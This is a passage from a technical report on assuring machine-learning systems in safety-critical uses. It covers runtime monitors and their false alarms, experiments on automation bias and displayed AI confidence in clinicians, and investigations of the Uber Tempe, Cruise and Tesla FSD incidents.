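The results for cats also show how false alarms add up when attacks are rare. If one cat image in 1,000 were adversarial, DEM would flag about 490 of the 999 correct outputs and would catch the one attack nine times out of ten. An expert would have to check hundreds of harmless images for each attack. At the rates for frogs, there would be about ten false alarms for each attack.

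Engineers can reduce false alarms by loosening the threshold, but the monitor then misses more errors. The right balance depends on the fallback. For the air taxi, a false alarm means a delay or a flight to another landing site, while missing a person could cause a death, which favours a strict threshold. But Torens and colleagues point out that false alarms can also become dangerous once the aircraft has used up its alternatives. Designers also have to decide whether the network may resume after an alarm. Allowing it to resume can make the system switch back and forth near a limit, but otherwise a single false alarm disables the network for the rest of the flight.

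### When developers can list every error

The trade-off disappears if developers know in advance exactly where the network is wrong, as they do for the collision-avoidance networks in the first section. The "safety net" of Christensen and colleagues overrides those networks' errors with a stored list of corrections. It misses no errors and raises no false alarms on the grid of flight situations.

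| System | Grid points | Network correct | Errors stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 2.2 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical manoeuvres | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 810,000 | 223 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of a current flight computer, but a full table needs at least 4 gigabytes. A worse network only makes the list longer, since even a poor network becomes correct on the grid once the list contains all its errors.

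Real aircraft fly between the grid points. The software rounds each situation to the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate. The guarantee therefore does not show that the advisory for the rounded situation suits the actual one. Other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier safety net, but only for a restricted set of speeds and times. The horizontal system is also much simpler than a real one, because it assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full-scale version would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792, so it is unclear whether the method would still save enough memory.

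### The case against relying on a monitor

For most networks, nobody can list the errors, and engineers disagree about how much a monitor should count towards approving such a network. Some would accept a network that nobody has shown to be reliable if a trustworthy monitor limits what the network can do. Cima and colleagues object to this as a general approach.

The first concern in these tests is the fallback. A simple system can brake a car or a taxiing aircraft, but stopping on a motorway or runway is dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Finding a way to reach a safe state may be the hardest part of the operation.

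Recognising danger can also be as hard as the original task. To detect that a network has missed another aircraft, a monitor has to find that aircraft itself. Cima and colleagues argue that if engineers can build a monitor that does this reliably, they would probably get a more reliable system by building the same ability into the main function.

Even a perfect monitor would not fix an unreliable network. A traffic detector that fails every ten minutes does little to help the pilot avoid traffic, even if it reports every failure. The switch between the network and its fallback can also introduce new behaviour that is hard to analyse. Cima and colleagues cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture, triggered by maintenance and safety tests.

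One proposal is to give the network as small a job as possible, such as interpreting single images, and leave tracking over time to conventional software. A check for out-of-distribution inputs would still be essential, but it would be part of the component that engineers have to prove reliable, and including it would not lower the standard of proof for the network.

Supporters of bounding reply that some functions are too complex to prove safe before use, and that a monitor offers another route to approval. Torens and colleagues take this view, and note that EASA's 2024 guidance allows an additional layer of protection where other evidence leaves too much risk. The ASTM standard's appendix gives an example in which the "complex function" is a human pilot. Nobody can verify a pilot's brain, but a fairly simple system can recognise that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pull it up.

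Both positions are reasonable, but for different hazards. A simple monitor provides strong protection when the hazard is easy to measure. Comparing a height with a limit of 50 metres is far easier than recognising people from the air, and satellite navigation can show that an aircraft has left the centreline without using images. Cima and colleagues accept that the architecture can be valid where it is feasible, but their objection holds when a detector overlooks a pedestrian, because no simple measurement reveals that error. Torens and colleagues acknowledge that the ASTM standard gives only generic advice on where to set the limits, and little on how the architecture fits into aviation's assurance levels.

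### Who tests the monitor?

A monitor can make a safety case weaker if its developers assume that it works. Suppose that a detector is wrong on 1 frame in 1,000 and that the safety case credits the monitor with catching 99% of these errors. The claimed confident-error rate is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of errors, engineers need to test it on about 300 errors and find that it catches them all. The detector takes about 300,000 frames to produce that many errors. By the rule of three, they would need the same number of frames to prove the rate of 1 in 100,000 directly. The monitor may well make the system safer, but it does not reduce the testing needed to prove that rate.

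Engineers can collect errors faster by provoking them, as the German researchers did with tape and Katz and colleagues did with simulated attacks. Zoppi and colleagues rotated photographs and added noise. The 99% figure then holds in service only if natural errors are as easy to catch as the provoked ones. It also has to hold in each condition separately, because fog may cause the monitor and the detector to fail at the same time.

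A faulty monitor can also corrupt the evidence about the network. CUBICS needs a component that recognises the current situation, so that each success or failure counts towards the right estimate. Herd and colleagues simulated mistakes in this step and concluded that they mainly blur the differences between situations. Their formulas imply a worse effect for rare situations, where such mistakes can inflate both the estimate and the confidence in it. If the component wrongly records 1% of the clear daytime cases as fog at dawn or dusk, it adds 42 people, about 27 of whom the network detected, to the 22 already in that group. The estimated recall in fog doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, although nobody has tested the network on any more people in fog.

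## Experiments with people: how displayed confidence changes reliance

In many systems, the last monitor is a person. A radiologist checks the marks that software puts on a scan, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. The applicant relies on this person to notice when the model is wrong, even when its output looks certain. Researchers have tested how well people do this, often by deliberately showing them wrong outputs.

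### Clinicians who receive wrong suggestions

People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the suggestions were simulated. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

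| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. To separate the two, researchers need to know how the same people perform without help. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

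The product marks a region only if its suspicion score is at least 10 out of 100. When it misses a cancer, the reader therefore sees no score to question, as with a pedestrian that a detector overlooks completely. The readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47).

When the AI raised a false alarm, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Everyone read without AI first, so practice could explain part of this improvement, but it can hardly explain why the readers did worse on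 cancers the AI missed.

Experience protects against automation bias unevenly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each group produced only 30 such readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a colleague.

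### What an inflated score adds

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) varied the calibration of the confidence score, which none of the studies above did. In the experiment, 126 people recruited online judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. In the table, misuse means adopting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice.

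| Average score shown | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Ten points of overconfidence thus removed about two fifths of the benefit people would otherwise have had from the AI, and ten points of underconfidence removed slightly more. Underconfidence gives an automatic fallback a safety margin, but when a person makes the decision, it also leads them to reject good advice.

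A high score can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI displayed high certainty and about 5.6 when it displayed low certainty. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19% of readings after seeing the AI's output, mostly upwards, but changed their category in only 10%. That study had no second reading without AI, so some of the added confidence may come from the second reading itself.

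Effects were weaker in other experiments. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues showed rain forecasts to 150 people and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 but made no difference to how much people said they trusted the model. With 30 people per version, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

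Decisions followed the forecasts more closely only when Nizri and colleagues also exaggerated the calibrated probabilities. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so if they read 90% as 80%, the screen shows 90% when the true probability is 80%. This may help with everyday decisions, such as planning a picnic, but it makes the displayed score deliberately overconfident. A certifier would need to know whether an applicant has done this, because a log of displayed scores would no longer be evidence of the model's accuracy.

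### Why people do not notice

In the overconfident group of Li and colleagues' experiment, only 11 of 42 people recognised that the AI was overconfident. They had practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. Even with the answers, ten photographs would have been too few, because an AI with an accuracy of 70% gets at least eight out of ten right 38% of the time. Telling 70% from 80% with reasonable reliability takes about 110 cases. Errors are rarer in a more accurate system. If the confidence score is 0.999 and the true accuracy is 0.99, an operator has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 outputs.

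With enough feedback, people can learn. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants judge over 50 trials whether an AI had correctly said which colour of dots was more numerous. The two colours were in fact equally numerous, so the only useful clue was the AI's score. After each trial the participants learned whether their judgement was right. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

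log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the displayed score, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. In the overconfident condition, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. At these values, the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right falls from 70% to 32% for a score of 0.6, but rises from 85% to 99% for a score of 0.9. Greater trust in very high scores was appropriate here because the AI's errors had lower scores than its correct answers, but it would be dangerous with a model that makes its errors at 0.99.

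The experiment made learning easier in other ways too. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in roughly nine minutes. An operator whose system errs once in 1,000 outputs would need about 25,000 outputs to see as many errors, and would have to discover that each one was wrong. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. In a condition where higher scores meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

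Physicians had much more trouble with indirect feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians decide whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or poorly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51 out of 100 respectively, although the correct rating was 50 for both groups.

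In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, yet the physicians still rated it at 67.6 and 47.2. Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting a label is partly reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about an invented disease. But the outcomes gave the physicians enough information to reject the labels, and most did not use it.

People may become more over-reliant on a system the longer they use it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that reliance grows with every satisfactory use, while serious failures are too rare to correct it. They present this as a hypothesis, without new data.

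Users' skills can also fade when the system is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that evidence on deskilling is still scarce. If the effect is real, using AI weakens the skill doctors need when it misses something.

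### Two groups of skin doctors, two opposite errors

People don't always rely too much on AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports on dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI. They adopted its advice in 10% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

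Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the same two measures on 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered written questions with help from a language model that cited its sources. They adopted correct advice in 64% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 65%. The studies used different tasks and systems, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear, but the difference shows that there is no single "human catch rate" that an applicant could copy from a study into a safety case.

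Reliance also depends on how certain people are of their own answers. In a test with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer will therefore often reject a correction.

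### Tests of remedies

Showing people an AI's confidence score seems to make them less likely to rely on the AI too much but more likely to rely on it too little. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports both effects in a comparison of people who saw the score with people who did not. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's actual performance but did not improve the decisions they made with its help.

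Warning people that an AI is overconfident can also make them trust its answers less. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with another 126 people, told them whether the AI was overconfident, and gave them the right answers during practice. Of those who used the overconfident AI, 74% recognised its overconfidence, and misuse fell from 41% without a warning to 32%. But disuse rose from 73% to 80%, because people also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, which was not significantly better than the 7.2 without a warning and well below the 12.5 for people with a calibrated AI.

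Many designers ask the user for a judgement before the AI's answer appears. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first in this way, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% once they saw the model's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that one did. A first judgement evidently did not protect them from an error that looked well founded. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it is unclear whether the step helped. The numbers are also small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder.

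Less directive advice did not help either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases on which the AI often performed badly. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, and others saw a few options to consider or avoid. The researchers had reason to expect that options would leave more room for independent thought.

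| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The best evidence that experts can cope with poor advice comes from an experiment in which many physicians adjusted a poor recommendation to a neighbouring dose of fluids or drugs, which was often the better choice. Even so, none of the advice formats differed significantly from no advice, and physicians moved towards the exact recommendation about equally whether it was good or poor.

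Training has not removed automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model. The trial's registration gives a sample of 44 and requires all participants to have completed a course on using such models. Diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group given wrong advice on three of six cases and 84.9% in the group whose advice contained no planted errors. Because all the participants had taken a course, the trial cannot show how much training helps.

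The best replicated finding across these studies is that wrong advice leads some clinicians away from right answers. This effect appears with both simulated and commercial systems, and with both images and text. Its size varies greatly, as does how much experience protects against it. Direct evidence that an inflated confidence score increases misuse comes mainly from Li and colleagues, with some support from the early trials of Li and Steyvers. Results on displaying confidence and on providing explanations are mixed.

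### From short tasks to long shifts

These experiments differ from real work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Wrong outputs were far more common than in an approved product, making up 30% of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms for Dratsch and colleagues and occurring in 28 of the 60 cases for Taib and colleagues. Someone who meets an error every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than someone who meets one a year, so the experiments may understate over-reliance. They may also overstate it, because no patient was at risk and a clinician at work can usually consult the patient's history or a colleague.

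None of the participants flew an aircraft or drove a car. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, while a driver may have a second or two and must first notice that a decision is needed. A session of 50 short trials also does not reproduce the conditions of the fatal Tempe crash, in which the safety driver had to watch an automated car for long periods with little to do. Pilots rehearse failures in simulators and usually work in pairs, which may help, but these studies do not measure how much. The findings may not carry over even between medical specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound scanning.

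### How much credit to give the person

As with a runtime monitor, the credit for a human reviewer depends on the share of the model's errors that the person lets through, and an applicant can easily get that share wrong. Suppose a model misses 2 cancers per 1,000 women. If the applicant uses the readers' unaided sensitivity of 71% from the study by Taib and colleagues, 0.58 cancers per 1,000 remain undetected. With the AI running, the readers' sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 39%, which leaves 1.22 per 1,000 undetected. The applicant must therefore test the person together with the model, and on the model's errors.

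A second problem is that an error with a high score can get past both the threshold and the reviewer. In the first section's example, a model made 180 errors, and a threshold stopped the 80 with low scores. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors with low scores but only 40% of those with high scores, which is 58% of all 180. An applicant might apply that 58% to the 100 remaining errors and claim that 42 get through. But those 100 all have high scores, so 60 get through. The threshold and the reviewer are not independent, since both respond to the same score.

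A legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act, is not evidence of how often operators miss confident errors. If operators catch all of about 30 independent confident errors in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss at most 10% of such errors. An applicant can stage that many in a simulator or a reading room, provided that the operators don't know when to expect them. If no such test has been done, the safety case should meet its target even if operators catch no confident errors.

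## Road vehicles: crash and defect investigations

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, looked up about one second before the impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash largely from the car's records. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot make rules.

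### Tempe: how the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combined their data, labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
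| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

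The software based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and a goal assigned to objects of that kind. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position contains no speed or direction, so after most changes the woman appeared to be standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a second measurement, the assigned goal determined the prediction. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to follow the lane, but the woman was walking across it.

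The software could predict that somebody would cross between crosswalks, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not consider jaywalkers. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved almost six metres sideways between the first detection and the moment the software placed her partly in the car's lane. A tracker that kept her earlier positions when her label changed would have shown that movement.

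For much of this period, the car still had time to stop. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking no later than about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the software had been tracking her for 3.4 seconds and had changed her label at least five times.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second. This "action suppression" gave it time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the driver time to take over, but it did not alert the driver. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent braking. After that second,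 the car could no longer avoid a collision within the limits. The design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, the car would have started braking at 1.2 seconds but still hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, because the limits made the braking build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s² each second), the speed would have been about 23 mph. Uber also removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. That is weak evidence of general improvement, since engineers had revised the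 software with this crash in mind.

### Was the software overconfident?

The NTSB's record of the crash lists labels and paths but no confidence scores. Nobody outside Uber can therefore tell whether "vehicle" had a score of 0.99 or 0.40, though the frequent label changes make a steady 0.99 unlikely. A classifier often switches between two labels when their scores are close, because a small change in the data can reverse their order.

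The best documented failure here is a fault in how the system used its outputs, one of the four kinds described in the first section. Each new label erased the software's record of the woman's movement, however doubtful that label was. One could also call the path predictions overconfident, since none in the table put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. But this is an interpretation, because there are no probabilities to compare with outcomes.

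The label changes could have served as a warning even without a calibrated score. For example, a runtime monitor could slow the car whenever an object near its path changes label three times in two seconds. The number of false alarms would depend on how often harmless objects change labels, and the NTSB gives no figures on that.

Uber's software design did not account for jaywalkers, although safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met them while the software was driving. Uber had even trained the drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The company restricted testing to certain roads, to speeds up to 45 mph and to most weather, but allowed it at night, so the crash happened inside the operational design domain (ODD).

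Its fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even if the software had done all the driving, one could only have concluded from the rule of three that the death rate was below about 1 per 190,000 miles. The US rate for human drivers is about 1 per 90 million miles. The record also depended on the safety drivers, who could prevent accidents that the software would have caused.

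### Two safeguards that did not work

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow when commands conflicted. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and agreed on which commands would take priority.

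Volvo simulated how its emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system would have prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Still, a fairly simple monitor built by another company might well have saved her life. Uber had already disabled it for automated driving, so the company's safety argument could not rely on it.

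The remaining safeguard was the driver. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB calls this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which falls under over-trust in the fourfold scheme.

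Uber's decisions made over-trust more likely and harder to notice. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. In those they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

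The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but a safety case cannot rely on the driver being attentive.

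The investigation led to six recommendations:

- The US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), should require a safety self-assessment from anyone who tests automated cars on public roads.
- NHTSA should evaluate those assessments, including how the company monitors its drivers' attention.
- Arizona should require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers.
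- Arizona should have experts review each application before it grants a permit.
- The association of state vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system.

None of the six mentions perception errors or uncertainty. A company could follow them all and still leave out of its assessment how often its software mislabels pedestrians, unless the reviewers ask.

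### Cruise: a wrong inference after a crash

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over, so it moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave this explanation in the recall report it filed with NHTSA the following month, and it changed the software on 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after such a crash.

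The software acted on a wrong inference as though it were right, which resembles local overconfidence. But the recall report gives no confidence score for "side impact", so it is unknown whether a confidence threshold could have stopped the manoeuvre. No driver was in the car to intervene.

### Tesla: a monitor that may not notice bad visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

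In 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
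| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| Suspected problem | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The monitor does not detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The last row shows how the investigation narrowed from the system's general reaction to its monitor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

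Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver had reacted in time. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary of the company's statements, this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Glare was only one of the conditions in these crashes, however, and fog or dust can hide a vehicle however the software processes the image.

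Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because the count may be incomplete and the number of miles driven in poor visibility is missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter on Tesla's crash data that a car sends no automatic report if the crash destroys its communication equipment, so the count may also miss some of the worst cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not yield a crash rate in fog.

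### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 questions, several of which concern evidence discussed in earlier sections. For each alert, NHTSA asks for the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert". It also asks how long the monitor takes to recognise reduced visibility, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert FSD disengages.

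The agency asks how much training and test data was used for two versions of the monitor's software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and how many of the examples included fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks how many bad conditions the software caught and missed, and how many good conditions it wrongly flagged or correctly left unflagged.

These four counts are far more useful than an overall accuracy figure. Suppose a test contains 10,000 video clips, 500 of them with poor visibility. A monitor that flags 400 of the 500 and raises 95 false alarms classifies 98% of the clips correctly, yet it misses one dangerous condition in five. However, the request does not explicitly require separate counts for fog, glare and dust, so good results in glare could hide failures in fog.

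NHTSA also asks which changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed hazards. Uber's delay before braking also addressed false alarms. Tesla's answer could show whether its changes made the monitor less sensitive to real fog.

Other questions concern the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to see the reasons and any safety tests. NHTSA also asks whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, matches what the system can do, including one that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had already told Tesla in 2025 that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers could encourage over-reliance. A driver who has read that the system can handle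 a whiteout has less reason to take over in fog, especially if the only warning is a silent yellow message.

NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted in answer to an earlier request. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

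Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on alert thresholds, false alarms and the radar document. By early December, NHTSA had apparently published neither Tesla's answers nor a decision, so the defect remains an allegation.

The three cases fit the fourfold scheme as follows:

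| Failure | Tempe | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident overall | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Local overconfidence | Possible, no scores published | Possible, no scores published | Possible, no scores published |
| Fault in how the system used the score, or in its monitor | Documented: lost tracking history, delayed braking | Unclear | Alleged: missing or late alerts |
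| Over-trust | Documented | No driver in the car | Suspected |

Of the Tesla entries, the third is the most relevant to a certifier. If FSD's detector never detected the vehicle ahead, it may have produced no score for it. The monitor should have detected the problem, and NHTSA's question about its threshold suggests that it relies on its own confidence value. That value may be overconfident in dust or glare, but only Tesla's test data could show whether it is.

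### What road standards require

Nothing in the Tempe car broke, and its software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it covers little of what went wrong.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning safety from hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate. Developers have to look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a pedestrian crossing between crosswalks, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They must reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and test widely enough to argue that unknown ones are acceptably rare. The limits of statistical testing described earlier apply to this last step.

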